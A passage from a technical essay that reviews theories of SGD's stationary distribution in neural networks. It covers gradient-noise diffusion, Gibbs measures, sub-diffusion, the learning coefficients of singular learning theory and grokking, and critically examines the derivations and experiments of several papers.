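where $\mathcal C$ is the loss summed over all examples plus the penalty from the prior. A broad minimum can therefore make up for a higher loss. If a minimum has a hundredth of the curvature in one direction, this is worth $\tfrac12\log 100$, or 2.3 nats. In a Gibbs measure at temperature $\tau$ the same breadth is worth $2.3\tau$, so more noise strengthens the preference for broad minima. Too much noise keeps the network away from low losses. Smith and Le therefore expected an optimal batch size in between.

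They trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on 1,000 MNIST images and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The network did not train at all with batches smaller than about ten. The best batch size was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude. It also grew with the momentum coefficient $m$ roughly as $1/(1-m)$, as their theory predicts.

These results support the diffusion more than they support the Gibbs measure. If we measure time as $\eta k$, the diffusion depends on the step size and batch size only through $\eta/b$, whatever its stationary distribution and even if training never reaches it. The MNIST results of Mingard and colleagues also fit this rule, although they used Adam. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 and the learning rate fourfold left the test error almost unchanged. The rule predicts which settings should give similar results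 but not whether more noise helps, which in their experiments depended on the loss function.

The predicted dependence on the number of examples, $n$, is more Bayesian. For the averaged loss, $T=\eta/2b$ doesn't depend on $n$. Smith and Le measure the noise relative to the summed loss, which is the loss used in a posterior, and obtain a noise scale of about $\eta n/b$. If the best noise scale stays the same as $n$ grows, the best batch size should grow in proportion to $n$. They observed a linear trend above about 20,000 examples.

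Smith and Le need a quadratic loss only to estimate the evidence, whereas Mandt and colleagues need one for the noise scale. To get from the diffusion to a Gibbs measure, Smith and Le need the noise to be steady and isotropic. They acknowledge that batch noise is neither, and rely on Keskar and colleagues' observation that it still drives SGD away from sharp minima.

### When the noise depends on the weights

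A regression with one weight $\theta$ shows that gradient noise can vary with the weight even when the average loss is quadratic. Let the inputs $x$ be standard Gaussian and the labels $y$ be independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, so that the best weight is zero. The average of the loss $(\theta x-y)^2/2$ is $\theta^2/2$ plus a constant. The gradient on one example is $\theta x^2-xy$, which has mean $\theta$ and variance $1+2\theta^2$, so the noise grows with the distance from the minimum.

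For general $a$, let the diffusion coefficient be $T(1+a\theta^2)$, where the regression has $a=2$. SGD computes each gradient before it moves, so the strength of a random kick depends on the point where the step starts. Mathematicians call this the Itô convention, and it places the diffusion coefficient inside both derivatives in the equation for the density $\rho$:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big[\theta\rho+T\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big((1+a\theta^2)\rho\big)\Big].$$

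In one dimension, a stationary density has no net flow, so the bracket is zero. Write $u=(1+a\theta^2)\rho$. Then

$$\frac{u'}{u}=-\frac{\theta}{T(1+a\theta^2)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\propto(1+a\theta^2)^{-1/(2aT)},$$

and dividing by $1+a\theta^2$ gives

$$\rho(\theta)\propto(1+a\theta^2)^{-1-\frac{1}{2aT}} .$$

This is a power law. The Gibbs measure with the loss as energy would have been a Gaussian, $e^{-\theta^2/2T}$. For the regression with $\eta=0.1$ and one example per batch, $T=0.05$, and the densities relative to their peaks are:

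| $\theta$ | Gibbs measure of the loss | Stationary density with growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |

The two distributions almost agree near the minimum, so an analysis confined to a small region around it works well. They differ greatly farther away. The variance of SGD's stationary distribution is $T/(1-aT)$, which becomes infinite at $aT=1$ even though the loss is still bowl-shaped.

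We can still write the result as a Gibbs measure at temperature $T$, but its energy is

$$\Phi(\theta)=-T\log\rho=\Big(T+\frac{1}{2a}\Big)\log(1+a\theta^2)$$

up to a constant. This energy contains the temperature. Changing the batch size therefore changes the energy as well, and one cannot measure the energy at one batch size and use it unchanged at another.

### Noise with a direction and weights that circulate

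Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, treat the general case. They define a potential $\Phi=-T\log\rho$ from the stationary density $\rho$ and show that $\Phi$ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic. In three small image classifiers, they found that the rank of the noise covariance, the number of directions with appreciable noise, was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights.

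Gradient noise cannot be isotropic in modern networks. The matrix $C$ is the covariance of $n$ gradients, so its rank is at most $n-1$. With 50,000 training images and 3.4 million weights, the noise at any one weight setting spans less than 1.5% of the dimensions of weight space.

Noise with a preferred direction can also keep the weights moving in circles. Take the loss $\tfrac12(w_1^2+3w_2^2)$ and the constant noise covariance

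$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation of Mandt and colleagues gives variances of $T$ for both weights and a covariance of $T/2$ between them. The potential is therefore

$$\Phi(w)=\tfrac23\,(w_1^2-w_1w_2+w_2^2).$$

Its minimum is in the same place as the loss's, but its valley runs along the diagonal, while the valley of the loss runs along the first axis. Subtracting the part of the motion that balances the noise leaves a steady flow with velocity

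$$\Big(\frac{2w_2-w_1}{3},\ \frac{w_2-2w_1}{3}\Big).$$

This velocity is always perpendicular to the gradient of $\Phi$, so it carries the weights around ellipses of constant density once every 10.9 units of time, or 109 steps at a step size of 0.1. The density stays the same while the weights circulate. A Langevin process with isotropic noise has no such flow at its stationary distribution. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine the stationary distribution or the motion within it.

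Chaudhari and Soatto also prove that SGD continually lowers the average of $\Phi$ minus $T$ times the entropy. This follows largely from the definition of $\Phi$ and doesn't show that SGD selects good solutions. The quantity that SGD lowers equals $T\,D(\rho_t\|\rho)$ up to a constant, where $\rho_t$ is the density at time $t$. That divergence never increases in any process whose next step depends only on its present state, including one built to find bad solutions. The informative part of their analysis is the equation that links $\Phi$ to the loss and the noise.

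They describe $\Phi$ as a function of the data and the architecture alone. But when the noise varies with the weights, their own equation gives the same energy as the regression example, and that energy depends on the temperature. They justify treating the covariance as constant by pointing out that the spectrum of the noise looked almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. However, two matrices can have the same spectrum but different eigenvectors, and the measurements follow only one path through weight space.

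To look for circulation, they trained a small fully connected network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each one. The changes in the weights contained slow oscillations, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods, unlike in Brownian motion. This evidence is only suggestive, because the oscillations did not form sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum, long correlations also occur in directions of low curvature without any circulation, and slow drift in the weights would also add low frequencies.

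The data determine $C(w)$ at every weight setting, so in principle $\Phi$ can be computed without training a network. In practice, that means solving an equation for a density in as many dimensions as there are weights. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* that an explicit formula exists only in special cases such as linear regression. A potential that can be computed only from the noise at every weight setting defines the bias of SGD, but it doesn't yet explain why that bias favours networks that generalize.

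### Energy as the cost of escape

At low temperature, the energy has a more concrete meaning. In one dimension, with loss $L$ and noise variance $C$, the same calculation as for the regression gives

$$\rho(w)\propto\frac{1}{C(w)}\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\int^w\frac{L'(v)}{C(v)}\,dv\Big).$$

As $T$ falls, the integral dominates. It adds up the small increases in the loss, each divided by the strength of the noise where it occurs.

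Suppose a barrier separates two minima. Minimum A lies 0.03 below the top of the barrier, and the noise variance on its side is 3. Minimum B lies 0.02 below the top, and the variance on its side is 1. Dividing each depth by the variance gives the energy barrier to escape, which is $0.03/3=0.01$ from A and $0.02/1=0.02$ from B. Minimum B therefore has the lower energy although its loss is higher. At $T=0.001$ the exponential factor favours B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, so SGD is more likely to be near B, where the noise is weaker, than near A, where the loss is lower.

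Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of reasoning to many dimensions in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* They use large-deviations theory, which estimates the probability of very rare sequences of random events. They prove that, for small steps, SGD's long-run distribution resembles a Gibbs measure with the step size as its temperature. The energy levels depend on the loss and the statistics of the noise, and the lowest-energy state need not be the global minimum of the loss.

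This recovers the Gibbs form without assuming isotropic noise or a quadratic loss. But the theorem concerns the limit of small steps, and applying it to a real network requires finding the most likely escape paths between the network's minima, which is no easier than computing Chaudhari and Soatto's potential.

### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

The ideal-gas account by Sadrtdinov and colleagues concerns networks whose outputs stay the same when all weights are scaled by a common positive factor. Normalization layers give many modern networks roughly this symmetry, one of those that can produce corrections of their own. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the predictions, but its length $r$ still affects training, because a step of the same size turns a longer vector by a smaller angle.

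The stationary length follows from a simple balance. The loss doesn't change along the weight vector, so the gradient and its noise are perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, each random step makes the vector longer. If each of the $d-1$ perpendicular directions has noise variance $\sigma^2/r^2$, one step adds $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ to $r^2$ on average. Weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda r^2$. The two are equal when

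$$r^4=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\lambda}.$$

For isotropic noise, the directions then follow a Gibbs measure with the training loss as energy and temperature

$$T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2r^2}=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}} .$$

Weight decay therefore raises the temperature in these networks. If we call $\lambda$ the pressure and $r^2/2$ the volume, the balance becomes the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature.

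Sadrtdinov and colleagues first ran a simulation on a function in three dimensions with artificial isotropic noise, for which they knew the exact stationary distribution. The average loss, entropy and radius all matched the theory. They then trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of step size and weight decay. Real batch noise isn't isotropic, so the energy in this experiment is the potential of Chaudhari and Soatto rather than the training loss. Because that potential is unknown, they could run only two of the four planned tests.

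In one, the radius followed the predicted law except at large step sizes and strong weight decay, once they inserted the measured value of $\sigma^2$. They acknowledge that this test follows from the diffusion without any thermodynamics. The other is a Maxwell relation, an identity between the rates at which thermodynamic quantities change. For the entropy $S$ of the stationary distribution, it predicts

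$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

They estimated the entropy from 1,000 snapshots of the weights per run, smoothed the results and found agreement within about 3%.

That is impressive for an entropy in 43,692 dimensions, but it doesn't test the energy either. The entropy is the entropy of the directions plus $(d-1)\log r$. Since $r$ is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, the second term contributes exactly $(d-1)/2$ to the left-hand side. The relation then holds if the entropy of the directions depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$, as it does for any potential, because the step size and weight decay affect the directions only through $\eta/r^2$, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. The experiment therefore confirms the balance of the radius and the role of $\eta\lambda$ but doesn't show which directions have low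 energy.

### A Gibbs measure over neurons

In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026), the energy comes from the loss itself. The networks have one hidden layer, and their output is the average of $N$ neurons. As $N$ goes to infinity, the network becomes a distribution $\rho$ over the parameters $\theta$ of a single neuron. Training uses squared error, weight decay and extra Gaussian noise at every step. The steps shrink as the network grows, so the batch noise disappears in the limit, while the added noise stays at temperature $T$.

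This added noise is isotropic, so the awkward covariance $C(w)$ never enters. The stationary distribution satisfies

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\Psi(\theta;\rho)/T},$$

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\big(h(x_j,\rho)-y_j\big)\,\sigma(x_j,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $h(x_j,\rho)$ is the network's output on training input $x_j$, $y_j$ the target and $\sigma(x_j,\theta)$ the output of one neuron. A neuron has low energy if it corrects the errors that remain and has small weights. But the remaining errors depend on all the neurons together, so $\rho$ appears on both sides, and one has to find a distribution that reproduces itself.

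The formula describes the distribution of neurons within one network, whereas the Gibbs measures above describe the distribution of whole networks over many runs. In this limit, the learned function does not vary between runs, because the stationary distribution is unique and every starting distribution covered by the theorem leads to the same function.

Without solving the equation, Liang and colleagues show that in the limit of zero temperature, that function consists of flat pieces that meet along at most $2P-1$ hyperplanes, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups, counting the case where one group is empty. Ten inputs in general position in a plane allow 46 such splits, so the pieces meet along at most 91 lines, however many neurons the network has. Under a further convergence assumption, the neurons' input weights also line up along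 at most that many directions. They observed this alignment in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on a small dataset.

With only two training points, at inputs $-2$ and $2$ and with equal labels, the function can bend only at $-1/2$ and $1/2$, between the data points. If the inputs are $-1/2$ and $1/2$, it can't bend at all. None of these results comes from fitting trained networks, so this account does better on both naturalness and prediction than the potentials derived from batch noise. But it is restricted to networks with one hidden layer and infinite width, trained with artificial noise for unlimited time. The bound on the number of creases is also of little use for predicting test error, because it grows with the training set.

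### Whether training lasts long enough

A stationary distribution describes training only if training reaches it. Within one basin of the loss, the effect of the starting weights along a direction of curvature $h$ takes roughly $1/(\eta h)$ steps to fade. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. At a step size of 0.1, the weights are still close to their starting values along directions with curvature below about 0.00013. The language model that Ji and colleagues examined had many nearly flat directions.

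Moving between minima takes far longer. Mandt et al. note that the time to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. With unit noise and $T=0.001$, a barrier of 0.01 in the average loss multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000, and a barrier of 0.1 multiplies it by about $10^{43}$. SGD may therefore equilibrate around one minimum without sampling minima in proportion to their evidence, as Smith and Le's Bayesian explanation requires it to do. Smith and Le's experiments lasted on the order of 10,000 steps.

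The gradient noise can also vanish as SGD approaches a minimum. If the labels in the regression example contain no noise, the gradient is $\theta x^2$ and its variance is $2\theta^2$, which is zero at the minimum, so SGD stops there. A network with more weights than examples usually has a continuum of such minima, and the one SGD reaches depends on the starting weights and the path. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used a narrow network partly to avoid this regime. The large effect of the initial scale in Peleg and Hein's experiments is also hard to reconcile with a unique stationary distribution, which would not depend on the starting weights.

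The experiments that look for a stationary state run much longer than usual. The million steps on CIFAR-10 amount to 2,560 epochs at a constant step size. Practitioners normally lower the step size during training, which lowers the temperature before the slow directions can adjust. Those directions would take even longer to adjust if the weights moved more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. Smith and Le themselves cite evidence from Keskar and colleagues that gradient noise helps most at the start of training, when the weights are still far from any stationary distribution.

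## Correcting the posterior for what SGD can reach

Under Brownian motion, the weights' typical distance from their starting point grows as the square root of time, so a hundred times as many steps carry them ten times as far. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that the weights of real networks instead spread faster than Brownian motion early in training and more slowly later on. Physicists call the slow phase sub-diffusion.

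In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the low-loss weights as a porous medium, like clay, in which SGD can reach some places more easily than others. They use this to derive a correction to the posterior.

### A diffusion equation with memory

The distance the weights move in $t$ steps can be modeled as $R(t)\propto t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}$. The walk dimension $d_{\text{walk}}$ is 2 for Brownian motion and larger for sub-diffusion. At $d_{\text{walk}}=3$, taking 100 times as many steps moves the weights only about 4.6 times as far.

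To model this, they replace the time derivative in the usual equation for the density $p$ with a fractional derivative of order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\partial_t^{\alpha}p=\nabla\cdot\big(D\,\nabla p+\gamma\,p\,\nabla L\big),\qquad \partial_t^{\alpha}f(t)=\int_0^t\frac{(t-s)^{-\alpha}}{\Gamma(1-\alpha)}\,f'(s)\,ds .$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss, $D$ the diffusion coefficient and $\gamma$ the strength of the loss's pull. (The paper prints the second term with a minus sign, but its own steady state requires a plus.) The fractional derivative combines all past rates of change and gives older ones less weight. Without the loss's pull, the mean squared distance grows as $t^\alpha$ instead of $t$, so $\alpha=2/3$ corresponds to a walk dimension of 3.

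Memory also slows the approach to a steady state. Differences from the steady state shrink as $t^{-\alpha}$ instead of exponentially, so at $\alpha=2/3$ the elapsed time must grow about 32-fold for the remaining difference to shrink tenfold. But the fractional derivative of a constant is zero, so the steady state is the same as in the ordinary equation, and sub-diffusion can affect it only through $D$.

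Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, use an ordinary Langevin equation with momentum to explain a power law in the distance SGD travels, so slow spreading doesn't prove that there is a porous medium. The exponent of the power law depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the momentum, the structure of the gradient noise and the curvature of the loss.

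Even without momentum, a loss with many different curvatures can produce sub-diffusion. In a direction of curvature $h$, the weights spread freely for a time of about $1/h$ and then stop spreading. If the number of directions near curvature $h$ is proportional to $h^{a-1}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, and the noise is equal in all of them, summing over the directions gives $R\propto t^{(1-a)/2}$. At $a=1/3$, this is the same law as $d_{\text{walk}}=3$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's claim that the traditional Langevin equation cannot capture sub-diffusion therefore holds only if one ignores the confining effect of the loss.

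### Two dimensions and a diffusion coefficient

The second quantity in the theory is the spectral dimension $d_s$, defined so that the volume a random walk visits in time $t$ grows as $t^{d_s/2}$. For Brownian motion in open space, $d_s$ is the number of dimensions. In a porous medium, dead ends and bottlenecks can make it smaller.

Suppose the volume of the medium within distance $R$ grows as $R^{d_f}$. A walk that fills this volume has visited about $R^{d_f}=t^{d_f/d_{\text{walk}}}$ by time $t$. Equating this with $t^{d_s/2}$ gives the Alexander–Orbach relation, $d_{\text{walk}}=2d_f/d_s$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use the learning coefficient $\lambda$ as the dimension of the medium:

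$$d_{\text{walk}}=\frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

This substitution is questionable because $\lambda$ measures how volume grows with the tolerated loss, while $d_f$ measures how it grows with distance. At an ordinary quadratic minimum with $d$ weights, $\lambda=d/2$. Free Brownian motion has $d_s=d$, so the relation gives a walk dimension of 1, the value for motion in a straight line at constant speed, instead of the correct value of 2.

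The learning coefficient also counts steep directions, although the weights can move freely only in flat ones. In Murfet's example, eight of the ten directions are steep, so $\lambda$ is half of eight, or 4, but the weights can move freely in only the other two. Making more directions flat gives the weights more room and lowers $\lambda$.

The diffusion coefficient follows from the walk dimension. It is a squared length divided by the time needed to travel that length. For a chosen length $\xi$, the time is proportional to $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$, and therefore

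$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-d_{\text{walk}}}=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

The length $\xi$ sets how coarsely one averages over the landscape. Its effect depends on whether it is larger or smaller than 1:

| $\lambda/d_s$ | Walk dimension | $D$ at $\xi=0.5$ | $D$ at $\xi=1$ | $D$ at $\xi=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

At a fixed $d_s$, a higher learning coefficient $\lambda$ raises $D$ if the length $\xi$ is below 1 and lowers it if $\xi$ is above 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe $D$ as higher where $\lambda$ is small, which is true only for $\xi>1$, but they use $\xi=0.5$ in their experiment. Whether $\xi$ is above or below 1 also depends on the unit of length. A complete formula would include a constant for the time needed to travel one unit of length, which would change with the unit, but the paper sets this constant to 1 everywhere.

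Using a single number for $D$ requires another approximation, since gradient noise differs between directions. The paper assumes that the noise is proportional to the curvature and shows that, for small learning rates and large batches, the noise matrix gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity. But this happens because all the noise goes to zero. If the noise is 1,000 times larger in one direction than in another, it is still 1,000 times larger after both shrink a millionfold, and the stationary distribution depends on that ratio.

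### The steady state and the posterior

Suppose $D$ is constant in some region and the density there has stopped changing. If there is also no net flow, the steady state is the Gibbs measure that an ordinary Langevin process would reach at temperature $D/\gamma$:

$$p_s(w)\propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/D}.$$

Let $L$ be the negative log-likelihood averaged over $m$ examples, and set $\gamma=1$ as the paper does for simplicity. Raising $p_s$ to the power $mD$ cancels the $D$ and turns the average into a sum, which gives $e^{-mL(w)}$, the likelihood of the data. Multiplying by the prior $\varphi$ recovers the posterior:

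$$p(w|S)=\frac{\varphi(w)\,p_s(w)^{mD}}{Z}.$$

Conversely, the steady state is the likelihood at temperature $mD$. Within the region, the correction therefore sets the temperature and removes the prior, but doesn't change which weights have the lowest energy.

The result also doesn't determine how SGD divides its time between regions with different $D$, because that depends on where $D$ stands relative to the derivatives, which the local derivation never uses. For two connected regions where the loss is zero, the fractional equation above reduces to $\nabla\cdot(D\nabla p)=0$ in the steady state. A uniform density solves this whatever the values of $D$, so regions with smaller $D$ take longer to fill but reach the same density. If $D$ instead stands inside both derivatives, as it does for noise that depends on where each SGD step starts, the density is proportional to $1/D$, and a region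 with $D=2$ is twice as dense as one with $D=4$.

$D$ is also too large to be the real temperature of a trained classifier, unless $\gamma$ is much larger than 1. With $\xi=0.5$ and sub-diffusion, $D$ is at least 1. In a quadratic bowl, each direction that the data determine well would then add at least half a nat to the average loss. Two such directions would add at least 1 nat, which is more than the 0.69-nat loss from guessing between two classes at random.

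### Testing the diffusion law

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the power law on several kinds of network. They continued training three small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 1,000 steps. They also took image classifiers trained on ImageNet and gave them a new output layer for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They trained this layer first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD. In each case they fitted a straight line to $\log R$ against $\log t$. The slope of this line is $d_s/(2\lambda)$, so multiplying it by twice the estimated $\lambda$ gives $d_s$.

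| Network | Slope | $R^2$ of the fit | Estimated $\lambda$ | Resulting $d_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 0.98 | 32 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 0.98 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 0.98 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | about 1 | 72.1 | 0.57 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | about 1 | 73.5 | 0.62 |

A high $R^2$ is easy to get when fitting a straight line to a smooth, rising curve on logarithmic axes. Earlier work by Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, which the paper cites, found that the distance can grow as $\log t$. If it did so from step 10 to step 1,000, with measurements evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, a straight-line fit would also have an $R^2$ of 0.98. The largest language model is barely sub-diffusive, since its slope is only just below the 0.5 of Brownian motion. The two image classifiers hardly moved. A slope of 0.004 means that the distance grew by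 at most about 3% over 2,000 steps, and a distance that includes the earlier Adam phase would look this flat whatever kind of diffusion followed.

The experiments also do not test the relation $d_{\text{walk}}=2\lambda/d_s$. Since $d_s$ is computed from the slope and $\lambda$, the ratio $2\lambda/d_s$ is always one divided by the slope. An independent test would have to measure the volume that SGD visits. Nor do the experiments independently test the paper's theorem that $d_s\le\lambda$ late in training, because with $d_s$ computed this way, the inequality only means that the slope is at most 1/2. The MNIST networks satisfied it, but TinyStories-1M trained with Adam did not, with $d_s=36.6$ and $\lambda=32.05$. In the published abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit their claim to plain SGD.

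The estimates of $\lambda$ are probably too low. The sampler took 400 steps from the trained weights and discarded none of them, but at the paper's step size, a direction constrained mainly by the sampler's spring term needs about a thousand steps to settle.

The resulting correction was unstable across fifty MNIST runs that differed only in their random starts. The estimates of $\lambda$ all lay between 18 and 24, but $d_s$ ranged from −0.33 to 15.5. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative values to negative estimates of $\lambda$ near the start of training, and keep them in the table for transparency. With $\xi=0.5$, the positive values 2.4 and 15.5 give diffusion coefficients of about 28,000 and 2. Temperatures in a steady state on one loss surface should not differ by a factor of more than 10,000 between runs.

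### Testing the match with the posterior

For the comparison with the posterior, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 512 points from two interlocking half-moons, starting from 500 random initializations. They dropped the runs that did not converge and grouped the remaining solutions into clusters. They then approximated the posterior using Langevin dynamics with batch gradients and compared the share of each cluster under both methods.

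SGD's shares differed visibly from the posterior's and favored one cluster. After tempering with $\xi=0.5$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was only 0.009 nats. The solutions tended to have low learning coefficients, as the theory predicts.

This is weaker support than it appears, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by comparing the measured distribution of SGD solutions with the theoretical one at different scales. They therefore used the same experiment to fit the parameter and to test the theory. In the invented example with three functions, fitting a temperature gave a divergence of 0.004 even though no temperature was correct. A convincing test would keep $\xi=0.5$ and predict the shares for another dataset or learning rate.

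The reference distribution also depends on SGD, because the posterior sampler started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest $\lambda$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify this by saying that their theory concerns the local posterior, but starting there means the result can't show whether SGD misses important regions elsewhere.

It is also unclear how the formula applies to clusters. The formula raises a density over weights to a power, which is different from raising a cluster's total share to that power. With 512 examples and $D\ge1$, the power would be at least 512, which would turn odds of 1.25 between two clusters into odds of about $10^{49}$. The close match must therefore depend on some other scaling.

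Finally, the runs may not have reached a steady state. Training lasted 200 epochs of four batches each, or 800 steps, at a learning rate of 0.01. Even with ordinary diffusion, the weights would still be near their starting values in directions with curvature below about 0.13, and memory would slow them further.

SGD may have no steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that even a small steady drift in the distance rules one out unless something confines the weights. They also acknowledge that label noise could keep the weights circulating. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites their equation as a model of sub-diffusion, but separately lists circulation and getting stuck in flat directions as ways SGD departs from Bayesian inference.

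### Drift along the zero-loss set

The LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* doubts that the theory applies to real networks, because its author sees no mechanism that would draw SGD to the points where flat regions intersect. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives such a mechanism for a simplified version of SGD. The weights start at zero loss and follow

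$$dX=-\beta\,\nabla V(X)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t ,$$

where $V\ge0$ is the training loss and $1/\beta$ plays the part of the learning rate. As $\beta$ grows, the loss confines the weights ever more tightly to the set where $V=0$, but the noise still moves them along it.

Take the loss $V=x^4y^2$, which is zero on both axes. It rises as $y^2$ near the $x$-axis, so $\lambda=1/2$ there, and as $x^4$ near the $y$-axis, so $\lambda=1/4$ there. If the weights start on the $x$-axis, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $|y|<\sqrt\epsilon/x^2$, so the valley is four times as wide at $x=0.5$ as at $x=1$.

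Because $y$ fluctuates much faster than $x$ moves, we can average over $y$. For a quadratic valley, $\beta V$ averages to 1/2, so the force on $x$, $-\beta\,\partial V/\partial x=-4\beta V/x$, averages to $-2/x$. The weights drift towards the wide end even though the loss is zero all along the axis, and the pull grows without bound near the crossing. In this fast-$y$ limit, weights starting at $x=1$ reach the crossing after half a unit of time on average, which is about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with gradient noise of variance 2 in each direction. They then continue along the $y$-axis and never return to the $x$-axis.

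For general losses, Larsson divides the zero set into parts by learning coefficient and multiplicity, and obtains a candidate process for each part. The process moves within one part until it reaches a more singular one, which has a lower coefficient, or the same coefficient and a higher multiplicity. The calculation suggests that the process ends in the most singular part it can reach along a continuous path of zero loss.

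This gives accessibility a precise meaning. As the amount of data grows, the posterior concentrates on the most singular solutions anywhere in parameter space, but the Langevin process may be unable to reach them from its starting point. The loss function and the starting point determine this difference, so there is no length scale to fit. The two limits differ, though, because Larsson keeps the training set fixed and lets the learning rate go to zero.

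Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process converges to the candidate, or that the separate parts can be joined into a single process. The loss must be real-analytic (described by a power series near every point), which excludes ReLU networks. The noise must be isotropic, so the method does not cover noise proportional to the curvature, which Larsson names as a case of particular interest.

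That restriction changes the outcome. The blog post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* ran real SGD on small models of the form $y=Q(w)x$ with noisy labels, where the average loss is $Q(w)^2$. The gradient noise is then proportional to $\nabla Q$. Two of the losses were

$$(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4 .$$

Both losses are zero on the line $w_1=0$ and most singular at the origin. Averaging over isotropic noise, as in Larsson's example, gives a drift towards the origin of $2/|w_2|$ for the first loss and $1/|w_2|$ for the second, strong enough to carry the weights there in both cases. Under SGD, the weights drifted towards the origin only for the first loss. On its line, $\nabla Q$ is not zero, so random batches keep pushing the weights off the line, and the loss moves them towards the origin as they return. For the second loss, $\nabla Q$ vanishes on the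 line, so the noise does too, and the trajectories stayed at a constant distance from the origin.

These models have only two weights, and their outputs are linear in the data. Even so, flat directions can attract the weights under isotropic noise and trap them under batch noise. The loss and the learning coefficients are the same in both cases, so a correction based on $\lambda$ alone can't distinguish them.

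### Grokking as a move between basins

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses the learning coefficient to compare memorizing and generalizing solutions. In this account, the posterior explains which solution is statistically preferred, and the optimizer determines when training reaches it. The glass account also attributes the delay in generalization to the optimizer's difficulty in reaching the solutions with the most volume, but it measures that volume directly.

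The task is addition modulo a prime $p$. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ neurons, each of which squares its input, and this makes it possible to calculate $\lambda$ by counting. The two numbers enter as a vector of length $2p$, so each neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, which removes one direction. If all other directions matter, each contributes 1/2:

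$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

For early memorization, the analysis freezes the incoming weights and lets only the $pK$ outgoing weights adjust. This gives a coefficient between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$.

These formulas do not produce the claimed order by themselves. In the main experiment, $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$. The memorizing solution has a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the formula for the generalizing solution gives 80,896. The paper allows for a lower generalizing coefficient if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons, but the network would have to use at most 343 for that coefficient to fall below the upper limit for memorization. The comparison is also uneven, because freezing the incoming weights removes directions that still exist in the full network.

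The measurements support the account better. Across 100 random starts, the coefficient estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. The sum of the curvatures followed the same course until the network generalized, but then began to rise while the coefficient kept falling, so the coefficient captures something that the sum does not.

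A falling coefficient during generalization still doesn't show that the difference in volume caused the move. Weight decay was active throughout and could have simplified the network by itself. The paper describes its theory as characterizing which basin the posterior selects, not directly analyzing SGD. The theory also doesn't predict how long the delay will last.

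## Corrections that come from symmetries of the parameters

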